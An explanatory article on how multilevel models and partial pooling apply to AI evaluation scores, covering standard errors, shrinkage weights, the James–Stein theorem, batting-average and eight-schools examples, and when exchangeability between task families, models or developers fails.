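# Partial pooling of AI evaluation scores in multilevel models, and when exchangeability fails

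## What is being estimated when scores from many tasks and developers are combined?

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks, grades the answers and reports the share that were right. A benchmark is a set of questions that many people reuse for evaluations. The scores come in groups, such as scores for questions on one topic, for variants of one programming task, or for models that one company built from the same base.

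A multilevel model, or hierarchical model, is a kind of regression that represents such groups explicitly. It estimates each group's value partly from the group's own results and partly from the results of the other groups, and statisticians call this partial pooling. The method is routine in the natural and social sciences, but *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes it as still largely absent from AI evaluation. (The word "model" has two senses in this field. An AI model takes the test, and a statistical model describes the results.)

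### One score and its error

Suppose a model answers 6 of 10 questions correctly. Its score is the proportion p = 0.6. Ten other questions of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different number, and the standard error measures how far such scores typically scatter around the true rate. For n questions marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended printing the standard error beneath every evaluation score. A model that gets 6 of 10 questions right has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.155, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, runs from 0.30 to 0.90. A model that gets 120 of 200 right has the same score, but its standard error is 0.035 and its interval runs from 0.53 to 0.67. The full GPQA Diamond benchmark, a test case in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), is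 about that size, with 198 science questions.

The formula works poorly on small benchmarks. A score of 9 out of 10 gives an upper limit of 1.09, which is impossible, and 10 out of 10 gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after ten questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks and advise against using them below a few hundred questions. By that standard, even the 200-question interval is borderline.

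### This set of questions, or questions like these?

The scatter has two sources. Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's long-run success rate on that question and εᵢ is the luck of the particular attempt. If the model attempts each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n,

where Var(x) is the variation in success rates between questions and E[σ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Repeating the test shrinks only the attempt term.

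In practice, scores vary both between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, which tests AI agents mainly on software work, reports on a GPT-5 agent attempting tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeds on about a third of these tasks, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark, depending on the model. The intraclass correlation here is the share of score variance that lies between questions.

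Whether Var(x) belongs in the error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark is supposed to sample. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions is not a source of error, because the score is not meant to describe performance on any others.

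In an example from Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. With 200 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error is 0.029 for benchmark accuracy and 0.035 for generalized accuracy. With six attempts at each, the errors are 0.012 and 0.024. With unlimited attempts, the error on benchmark accuracy vanishes, but the error on generalized accuracy remains 0.020 and can be reduced only by adding questions. For one attempt per question, the textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n) also gives 0.035, so an evaluator who reports it has chosen the wider population of questions, knowingly or not.

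That population is hypothetical, and it can change unintentionally. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Random noise and new testing software account for some of these changes, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It concluded that evaluators need to define the distribution they want to measure.

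The same choice arises for models and developers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examined a panel of three language models that graded the writing of second-language learners. If the panel represents language models in general, one coefficient of reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.93. If these three models are the only ones of interest, it is 0.98. The higher figure applies only to those three models, and the paper recommends that researchers state which claim they are making. Likewise, an average over five developers can describe those five companies or AI developers in general, and the second claim is more uncertain.

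### Levels of evaluation data

The smallest unit is the attempt, which is one try by one model at one task. Similar tasks form a task family, and families make up a benchmark. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the example of a crossword family, in which one task asks for a 3×3 puzzle, another for a 5×5 puzzle, and so on. They group tasks into families because success on tasks in the same family is correlated.

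The models also have levels. Models that descend from a common base by further training, merging or compression form a lineage, and a lineage usually belongs to a single developer. Tests of agents also involve a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions.

Some of these groups are nested, meaning each lies inside one larger group. Others are crossed, meaning they occur in many combinations. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual performance, tests every model on every benchmark in every language, so its data are fully crossed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) has both kinds, with questions nested in 14 subjects and six models that all answer the same questions. Crossing is often incomplete, as in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tried two scaffolds with 14 models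 on the GAIA benchmark but did not run every pair.

| Levels | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and questions | Nested | Six runs of each task at METR |
| Tasks and task families | Nested | 97 tasks in 46 families in one suite that Kwa and colleagues use |
| Models and lineages | Nested, until someone merges two lineages | Yi-6B and its chat version, Yi-6B-Chat |
| Lineages and developers | Mostly nested | Exception: a company further trains another company's open model |
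| Models and questions | Crossed | Six models on the same 1,497 questions in Mandujano Reyes |
| Models and scaffolds | Crossed, with gaps | 23 evaluations out of a possible 28 in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |

Treating related questions as independent can make the error bars too small. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each written in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller computed a standard error of 0.86 percentage points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when allowing for the clusters. The larger figure is about what 700 independent questions would give.

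Crossing can make comparisons between models more precise. When two models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between them. Mandujano Reyes started with a statistical model that had a term for each subject, and adding a term for each question cut the standard error of a difference between two AI models from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

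A missing scaffold label is harder to fix afterwards. On GAIA, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored 58.2% with one scaffold and 47.9% with the other. With 165 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance may account for part of the gap. But the gap is large enough that "o4-mini's GAIA score" is well defined only for a named scaffold.

### Three ways to pool

In an invented example, one model is tested on four task families. An analysis without pooling estimates each family's pass rate from that family's results alone. Complete pooling gives all four families the same estimate, 160 passes out of 260. Partial pooling combines each family's own results with that common value.

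| Task family | Passed | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Debugging | 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Data cleaning | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Crosswords | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The last column assumes that the families' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, called the between-group standard deviation, τ. The estimates for the two families with ten tasks move a long way towards the middle, while the estimate for the family with 200 hardly moves. This movement is called shrinkage, and its size depends on how the noise in a family's own score compares with τ. The partial column would match the complete one if τ were zero and the raw scores if τ were very large.

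No pooling treats a lucky run of ten tasks as an accurate measure of ability, while complete pooling assumes the model is equally good at editing files and at crosswords. Partial pooling avoids both errors, but if this model really is very bad at crosswords, the estimate of 0.47 is too high. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance sets one family apart from the others.

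The three choices recur at every level. Pilditch pools individual questions within a task, where the evaluator may have tried some questions twice and others ten times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, pools across whole domains, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark informs the estimate for another.

Most published scores pool completely. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, note that authors typically report a simple average across tasks. When the groups differ in size, this can estimate a quantity nobody wanted to know. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,257 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding questions, with an estimated success rate of 0.47, and 6,768 answers on reasoning questions, with a rate of 0.84. Averaging over all the answers gives about 0.78. That is the model's success rate on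 a mixture of 84% reasoning and 16% coding, set only by how many questions the benchmarks happened to contain. If the reasoning benchmarks had been half as long, the overall score would have dropped to about 0.74 with no change in the model.

Luettgau and colleagues' multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, where they say one would intuitively expect it. This is a more sensible number, but counting each domain once is also a choice, and a user who only writes code should ignore the overall figure. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single-task family, rather than 16 times as much or the same. Partial pooling improves the estimate for each group, but the analyst must still decide how much each group should count.

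### Log-odds, priors and posteriors

Pass rates must lie between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to add and average. Statistical models of pass-or-fail results therefore usually work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A pass rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a rate of 0.9 has 2.2 and a rate of 0.99 has 4.6. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 adds less than 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 0.90 to 0.99, also nine percentage points, adds 2.4. The larger increase is appropriate because the second change cuts failures from one in ten to one in a hundred. Any log-odds value also converts back to a rate between 0 and 1, so an interval calculated in log-odds cannot have an impossible upper limit such as 1.09 after conversion.

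Averaging rates gives a different result from averaging log-odds. For rates of 0.47 and 0.84, the first method gives 0.655, and the second gives 0.68 after converting back to a rate. The second figure describes a typical group rather than the mean of the groups' rates, and the gap between the two figures widens as the groups spread out. For this reason, Pilditch converts each question's estimate to a rate before averaging.

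Many of these analyses are Bayesian. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the values a quantity might have, and update it with the results to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, 10 passes out of 10 give a 95% credible interval from 0.72 to 1.00, whereas the standard-error formula gave an interval of zero width.

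Pilditch's default prior for a task's average is a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 0.05 and 0.95. The width of the prior for each question depends on the data, because the analysis uses all the questions to estimate how much they differ. Similarly, the results on debugging and data cleaning help set the prior for crosswords.

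## How does a random-intercept model decide how far to move each score?

A random-intercept model gives each group its own level and treats the levels as draws from one distribution that all the groups share. In its simplest form it has two lines:

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, sⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here yⱼ is the observed score of group j, such as an AI model's pass rate on one task family, and θⱼ is the score it would get with unlimited tasks of that kind. In the first line, chance scatters the observed score around θⱼ with standard error sⱼ. In the second, real differences between groups scatter the true scores θⱼ around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ.

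### The weight on a group's own score

There are two obvious guesses at θⱼ. The raw score yⱼ is off by luck, so its expected squared error is sⱼ². The common mean μ is off by however much this group really differs from the others, so its expected squared error is τ². A mixture of the two is

μ + w(yⱼ − μ),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Its error is w(yⱼ − θⱼ) − (1 − w)(θⱼ − μ). The two parts are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error is

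w²sⱼ² + (1 − w)²τ².

Raising w lets in more luck, and lowering it ignores more of the real difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

wⱼ = τ²/(τ² + sⱼ²).

Win Vector's *Partial Pooling*, a programming tutorial, derives the weight this way to explain a formula in Gelman and Hill's textbook on multilevel models. Bayes' rule gives the same weight. If both lines of the model hold, the posterior distribution of θⱼ is normal, with the mixture above as its mean and wⱼsⱼ² as its variance. The weight is therefore also the fraction of the raw score's error variance that remains after pooling.

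As the number of questions grows, sⱼ falls towards zero and the weight approaches 1, so a well-measured score barely moves. With few questions, sⱼ is large and the estimate is close to μ. For a group with no results, the estimate is μ. If τ is zero, every weight is zero, which is complete pooling. If τ is very large, every weight is close to 1, which approaches no pooling.

The formula has several names. *PEBS* (2026), which applies it to the human annotators whose ratings help train language models, traces it to Henderson's "best linear unbiased predictor" of 1975 and Morris's 1983 work on empirical Bayes.

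### Two families that both score 90%

Suppose μ is 0.60 and τ is 0.10, and two task families both score 0.90, one on 10 questions and the other on 200. A single pass-or-fail question with a pass rate of 0.60 has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the sampling variance of a family's score on n questions is s² = 0.24/n.

| | 10 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.0240 | 0.0012 |
| Weight w | 0.01/0.034 = 0.29 | 0.01/0.0112 = 0.89 |
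| Estimate | 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.69 | 0.60 + 0.89 × 0.30 = 0.87 |
| Standard error of the raw score | 0.155 | 0.035 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.084 | 0.033 |

A score of nine out of ten is weak evidence for a true rate of 0.90 in this population. That rate would be three between-group standard deviations above the mean, whereas a family with a true rate of 0.70, only one standard deviation above it, would get nine or more out of ten about 15% of the time. A score of 180 out of 200 is much stronger evidence, because a family with a true rate of 0.70 would almost never score that high.

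The weight also equals n/(n + 0.24/τ²), which here is n/(n + 24). The shared distribution counts for as much as 24 extra questions answered at the average rate, so a family with 24 questions moves halfway to the mean. The shared distribution would count for 96 questions if τ were 0.05, and for 6 if τ were 0.20.

The 0.24 is calculated from the common mean, which matters for small groups. The textbook standard error uses the family's own score instead, which would give s² = 0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009, a weight of 0.53 and an estimate of 0.76. For a family that scored 10 out of 10, this method would give s² = 0 and a weight of 1, so the model would not move the score at all, even though it looks the most inflated by luck.

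### Where μ and τ come from

In practice an evaluator has to learn μ and τ from the same scores. Putting the two lines of the model together, the observed scores follow

yⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ² + sⱼ²),

so their spread has a part due to real differences and a part due to luck. The number of questions fixes the second part, and subtracting it leaves the first. Suppose 20 families of 50 questions each average 0.60, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. The variance of the scores is 0.0144 and luck accounts for 0.24/50 = 0.0048 of it. That leaves τ² = 0.0096, or a τ of about 0.10.

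The subtraction can come out negative. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, for example, they would vary less than they typically would by chance alone. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) applies the weight formula to language models' accuracy on single topics within a benchmark. It sets τ² to zero in such cases, which makes every group's weight zero too.

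When estimating τ², it is easy to forget to subtract the noise from the variance of the raw averages. Win Vector's tutorial simulates ten locations with three observations each. It sets τ to 3 and the standard deviation of the noise in each observation to 10, so the right weight is 9/(9 + 33.3) = 0.21. But its code uses the full variance of the ten raw averages as τ², which gives a weight of 0.48 in the printed example. Although this shrinks the averages too little, it still cut the average squared error over 1,000 simulations from 31.7 to 15.0. With μ and τ known, the formula would have cut it to about 7.

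The model also has to estimate the centre that scores move toward. Weighting every task equally lets large families dominate, while weighting every family equally gives full weight to scores that are mostly noise. The usual compromise is to weight each family by 1/(τ² + sⱼ²). For the four invented families with 10, 200, 40 and 10 tasks, the three methods give 0.615, 0.625 and 0.629, so the choice makes little difference in this example.

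Empirical Bayes estimates μ and τ once, then plugs those values into the formula as if they were known. Full Bayes puts prior distributions on μ and τ and averages the shrunken estimates over the possible pairs of values, weighting each pair by its posterior probability given the scores.

The difference is mostly in the uncertainty. Suppose that, given the evidence, τ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. For the family with 9 passes out of 10, the first value gives an estimate of 0.63 and the second gives 0.75. Their average is 0.69, the same as before, but the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.084 to 0.102 because it now includes the uncertainty about τ.

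Plugging in τ = 0 is the worst case, because the formula wⱼsⱼ² then gives every group a variance of zero around the common mean. A full Bayesian analysis would leave some probability on small positive values of τ. Empirical Bayes intervals can also be corrected. Fogliato and colleagues used one such correction, and on most datasets their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. With hundreds of groups, the empirical Bayes and full Bayesian approaches nearly agree, but a handful of groups provides so little information about τ that the prior starts to matter.

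### Pass-or-fail versions

The normal model treats a pass rate as a continuous measurement with a known error, which works badly near 0 and 1. Two common alternatives model the number of passes directly. Both start from

passesⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ),

and they differ in the distribution that the groups' true rates pⱼ share.

The beta-binomial model uses a beta distribution, which covers only the values between 0 and 1:

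pⱼ ~ Beta(φκ, (1 − φ)κ).

Here φ is the mean rate, and a larger κ means the groups are more alike. For given φ and κ, the posterior mean is (passesⱼ + φκ)/(nⱼ + κ), so the shared distribution counts as much as κ extra questions. A mean of 0.60 and a between-group standard deviation of 0.10 correspond to κ = 23. The two families that scored 0.90 then get estimates of 0.69 and 0.87, as they did under the normal model.

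The other version puts normal random intercepts on the log-odds scale:

ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = α + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Now α is the log-odds of a typical group and τ is in units of log-odds. The estimates have no simple formula, so software has to compute them numerically. But predictors and further levels of grouping are easy to add, so multilevel analyses of pass-or-fail data often take this form. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, reports on a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The analysts modelled success on five tasks both with separate effects for each task and with partial pooling across tasks. They chose a pooled version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts each observation from the others.

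Shrinkage on the log-odds scale looks uneven in percentages. Halfway between 50% and 99% is 91% on the log-odds scale, but about 75% on the percentage scale. For a given weight, a score near 100% therefore moves fewer percentage points than it would if the model shrank percentages directly.

The weights differ between scores, though. The log-odds of a very high score depend on only a few failures. The error variance of the log-odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.05 for 75 passes out of 100 and 1.0 for 99 out of 100. Suppose a typical group passes 60% and τ is 1. After 75 passes, the most probable true rate is 0.74, which is 5% of the way from the observed score to the mean in log-odds. After 99 passes, it is 0.96, a third of the way.

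Both moves are small in percentage points, but the second raises the estimated failure rate from 1% to nearly 4%, which is a big change when counting rare failures. A score of 100 out of 100, whose raw log-odds are infinite, gets an estimate of 0.97. Success rates near zero shift in the same way, so a model that solved 1 task in 100 may get an estimate several times as high.

### The James–Stein theorem

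The formula assumes that the true values come from a shared distribution, but a theorem from the 1950s and 1960s justifies shrinkage even without that assumption. A sceptic could object to the assumption because somebody simply chose file editing, debugging and crosswords for a benchmark and did not draw them from a distribution.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered independent, normally distributed measurements of several unknown means, each with variance 1, and showed that using each measurement as the estimate of its own mean is not always the best policy. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule that does better. Pick any target μ in advance, add up the squared distances S = Σ(yⱼ − μ)² over the k measurements, and estimate each mean by

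μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(yⱼ − μ).

The k raw measurements have a total expected squared error of exactly k. If k is at least three, the James–Stein rule has a lower total, whatever the true means are. This result treats the means as fixed numbers rather than draws from a population, and they can describe unrelated quantities.

The size of the gain depends on the target, but even a bad target does not increase the total error. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) states that the total error for k means is at most k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D), where D is the sum of the squared distances from the true means to the target. With 18 true means that all equal the target, the total error drops from 18 to 2. It is at most 10.5 if the true means typically lie one standard error from the target, and at most 17.5 if they typically lie five standard errors away.

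This is possible because noise spreads measurements out. The expected value of S is D + k, so on average the raw scores lie further from the target, in total, than the true means do. Moving every score toward the target by a suitable fraction of its distance corrects for this. With enough measurements, S gives a rough estimate of that fraction.

The James–Stein rule is also the random-intercept formula with an estimate in place of 1 − w. If the true means come from a normal distribution around μ, then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), which equals 1 − w when s is 1. Efron and Morris note that this makes James–Stein an empirical Bayes method. Their risk formulas show that having to estimate τ loses 2/k of the improvement that a known τ would bring, which is a ninth with 18 groups and half with four.

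When S is small, the multiplier becomes negative and moves scores past the target, so it is always better to replace a negative multiplier with zero. Analysts usually shrink scores towards their average rather than a target chosen in advance. Estimating that average uses one more degree of freedom, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and raises the minimum number of groups from three to four.

### Eighteen batting averages

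Efron and Morris complained that few people were using the theorem, partly because statisticians doubted that the gains would be worth the trouble. They tried it on baseball batting averages, which are hits divided by official attempts, or at bats. They took 18 major-league players who each had 45 at bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. The rest of the season was long enough to give a fair approximation of each player's true average.

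| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

They first transformed the averages so that the variance due to luck was about 1 for every player. The rule gave a weight of 0.21 to a player's own record and 0.79 to the mean of all 18. On the transformed scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5, and the new estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

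Efron and Morris retold the example in 1977 on the plain batting-average scale, and Kurz (2019) reproduces that version in *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You*. In it, shrinkage reduces the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022 and improves the estimates for 16 of the 18 players. Clemente is the one player whose estimate improves in this version but not in the first. His raw average was too high by .054, and his shrunken average was too low by .056 in the first version and by .052 in the second.

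The gain was large because 45 at bats give very little information about a hitter. Luck alone would give the 18 averages a standard deviation of about 0.066, and their actual standard deviation was 0.070. Predicting .265 for every player would have produced a total squared error of 0.024, hardly worse than James–Stein. *Hierarchical Models*, a set of course notes, compares the three kinds of pooling by how much probability each assigned to the later results. The average log scores, where higher is better, were −4.62 without pooling, −4.06 with complete pooling and −4.01 with partial pooling. So the baseball data are strong evidence against estimating each player from his own small sample alone, but only slight evidence that partial pooling beats complete pooling.

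Data from only 18 groups determine τ loosely. A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling, fits both pass-or-fail versions to 18 baseball players. In the beta-binomial version, plausible values of κ give a player's own 45 at bats anywhere from a fifth to twice the weight of the shared distribution. In the log-odds version, the data are consistent with no real differences between players. The estimates also depend on which bell-shaped curve the analyst picks. They range from 0.22 to 0.32 in the beta-binomial version and from 0.24 to 0.29 in the log-odds version, with Clemente at the top of both ranges.

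Efron and Morris say they chose examples where they expected the method to work, but they included Clemente as a hard case and report that they suppressed no negative results. Task families that differ as much as file editing and crosswords would give a larger τ and a smaller gain from pooling.

### Total error and individual error

The James–Stein theorem concerns the sum of squared errors over all groups, averaged over repeated measurements, so the error for a single group can still increase. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for one group can rise to about k/4 times its value without shrinkage, where k is the number of groups. For their 18 players, the maximum was 4.6 times.

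Partial pooling makes the estimate worse for a player like Clemente. Everyone knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter, but the formula's only data on him were his 45 at bats. Efron and Morris suggest a cap on how far any one estimate may move. One version of it gives him .351, very near the truth, keeps 80% of the total reduction in error and lowers the worst-case factor from 4.6 to 1.5. But the cap also limited the move for Munson, whose .178 really was bad luck, and his error, already the largest of the 18, grew by more than a third. It was impossible to tell from the early averages alone which of the two was the real exception.

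When μ and τ are known, shrinkage changes a group's expected squared error from sⱼ² to w²sⱼ² + (1 − w)²(θⱼ − μ)². The new error is smaller exactly when the group's true value θⱼ lies within √(sⱼ² + 2τ²) of the mean. That range is 0.39 to 0.81 for the ten-question family above and 0.45 to 0.75 for the 200-question family. If the normal distribution is right, 96% of ten-question families and 85% of 200-question families fall inside these limits. Shrinkage increases the expected error of the rest, which are the groups furthest from average.

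The theorem therefore doesn't help an evaluator who cares about a single score. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) makes this point about companies that want to use old experiments to improve the estimate from a new one, and develops other estimators for that case. One of them applies a hypothesis test before using any of the old data.

Unequal sample sizes weaken the guarantee further. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) notes that the classical theorem assumes independent measurements with equal variance. Benchmarks with 10 questions on one topic and 200 on another do not meet the equal-variance condition.

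Efron and Morris also analyzed rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate also had the largest standard error, and after shrinkage it dropped to 12th place. Shrinkage towards a common mean can change the order of the groups when their standard errors differ, but not when they are equal. The new order here is probably better.

But no sensible rule still guarantees an improvement for every possible set of true values. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) shows that, if each group's squared error counts equally, such a guarantee can require shrinking the best-measured groups the most, whereas the random-intercept formula shrinks those groups the least. Such formulas can offer a weaker guarantee, studied in *Ensemble minimaxity of James-Stein estimators* (2022), of improvement on average over true values drawn from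 the shared distribution. The sceptic who denied that this distribution exists could accept the original theorem but not this version.

In Fogliato and colleagues' tests, shrinkage usually reduced the average squared error, but it raised the error from 0.0010 to 0.0016 on the text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench. Their method shrinks each score towards a regression prediction rather than a common mean. On these tasks, the predictions were poor and the raw scores were already precise.

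Shrinkage does worse when the small groups are also the unusual ones. Suppose that μ is 0.60 and τ is 0.10 across a benchmark, but that all its ten-question families are easy, with a true pass rate of 0.90. The expected squared error for those families is 0.009 for the raw scores and 0.046 for the shrunken scores, five times as much. The formula gives these families' raw scores the least weight because they have the fewest questions, and it cannot account for their being easy.

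## What does exchangeability require, and how do known differences between groups break it?

The random-intercept model gives every family the same prior distribution, θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²), based on the judgement that the families are exchangeable. As a result, it shrinks even families known to be easy towards the benchmark's average.

### Swapping the labels

Let p(θ₁, …, θₖ) be the evaluator's probability distribution for the true values of k groups before any scores come in. The values are exchangeable if

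p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(k))

for every permutation π of the labels 1 to k. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives this definition for single observations, such as patients' responses to a drug, and then applies the same idea to the means of whole groups. In practice, an evaluator can imagine that somebody swaps the names of two groups. If that would change what the evaluator expects of either one, the groups are not exchangeable.

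*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) notes that the condition also covers pairs and larger sets. Two AI models that share a base model may each look like all the others individually, but an evaluator expects their scores to be more alike than those of other pairs, so the condition fails for pairs.

Exchangeability concerns the true values, so it does not require equally good measurements. A family with 10 questions and a family with 200 can be exchangeable if the number of questions doesn't indicate how difficult they are. Exchangeability also concerns beliefs held before seeing the results, so it isn't violated when the evaluator later expects more of a family that scored 90% than of one that scored 30%.

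### De Finetti's theorem

The James–Stein theorem answers the sceptic who doubts the shared distribution by doing without it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti supplied a different answer, which later mathematicians generalized. If the evaluator would judge any number of further groups exchangeable with the present ones, then

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = ∫ p(θ₁ | φ) × … × p(θₖ | φ) p(φ) dφ.

The right-hand side first sets an unknown distribution, described by φ, and then draws each group's value independently from it. In the random-intercept model, φ stands for μ and τ. An evaluator who would accept any swap of names, however many families there were, has the same beliefs as someone who thinks of the families as draws from one unknown distribution, even if nobody actually drew them from one.

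The theorem does not give the shape of that distribution. Bernardo stresses that it proves only that a model and a prior exist. It generally does not specify the model and never specifies the prior. The normal distribution is therefore an extra assumption, and so are the priors for μ and τ.

The entry *De Finetti theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that the two-step form covers every exchangeable distribution only when the sequence is infinite. Suppose four AI models play each other head to head, equally often, and each is scored by its share of wins. An evaluator who knows nothing about the four can regard them as exchangeable. But the four win rates must average 50%, so a high rate for one means lower rates for the others, and the correlation between any two is −1/3. Independent draws from an unknown distribution cannot be negatively correlated, because a high value for one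 group can only suggest that the common mean is high too. With 100 models, the correlation would be about −0.01, which hardly matters.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980) showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that if k groups belong to a larger set of n exchangeable groups, some two-step model gives the probability of any event involving the k groups to within k(k − 1)/n. For five task families out of a possible 1,000, the error is at most 0.02. For five developers out of a possible 20, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A benchmark's author can always write another family of programming tasks, but there may never be many companies that train leading models. The shared distribution is therefore easier to justify for task families than for these developers, for whom it is closer to a convenient approximation.

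### Exchangeable groups can differ

The standard example is *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981), which analysed experiments in eight schools on special coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The estimated effects ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors between 9 and 18 points. The schools were exchangeable, even though coaching could work better in some than in others, because before the results there was no reason to expect more from one school's programme than from another's.

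The model estimates the size of the real differences from the data. The eight estimates have a variance of about 109, while chance alone would typically produce about 166, so the data are consistent with no real differences (τ = 0), but also with moderate ones. If τ were 5 points, the estimate for the school with the largest observed effect would fall from 28 to about 10. Complete pooling would give every school about 8.

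Lindley and Smith presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1971, and in the discussion the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether an exchangeable prior was realistic for schools. He said records showed that schools differ widely and that students from different social and ethnic backgrounds perform differently on tests.

Exchangeability allows wide differences between schools, since τ can be as large as the data require. But it fails for someone who has read in the records that one school's students usually do well and another's badly, because that person would not accept a swap of the schools' names. Lindley and Smith had acknowledged this limit in the paper, where they recommend their estimates only if exchangeability is realistic. As an example where it is not, they describe a field trial in which some crop varieties are controls and the others experimental,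 and they suggest assuming exchangeability separately within each group.

They also had some evidence that pooling schools can work. Other researchers had used their method to predict students' grades at 22 colleges from four admissions tests, fitting equations to 1968 data and checking the predictions against 1969 data. With all the data, pooling reduced the mean squared error only from 0.560 to 0.550. With a random quarter of the data, it reduced the error from 0.621 to 0.560, about what separate equations for each college had achieved with all of it. Pooling helped even though the colleges surely differed in ways that somebody could have looked up. But the comparison was with no pooling, so it doesn't show how much better a model that used the colleges' records would have done.

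In *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* (2006), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls an oral exam at which an examiner doubted that the 50 US states were exchangeable. Gelman pointed out that complete pooling and no pooling also treat the states as exchangeable, because they are the multilevel model with τ set to zero and infinity, respectively, and use no knowledge about particular states.

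This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because ignoring what is known affects the three methods to different degrees. A badly chosen common mean does no harm without pooling, but under partial pooling it distorts the estimates for the states with the least data.

### Which groups in AI evaluation are exchangeable?

In AI evaluation data, exchangeability is most plausible at the lowest levels and becomes harder to defend as the groups get larger and better known.

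| Groups | What an evaluator usually knows | Would a swap of names matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one question | Only their order | No |
| Questions on one topic by the same authors | Little, unless someone has rated their difficulty | Usually not |
| Tasks in a crossword family | The size of each puzzle | Yes |
| Task families | The type of work, and sometimes how long it takes people | Often |
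| Lineages | Size, training compute and release date of the base model | Yes |
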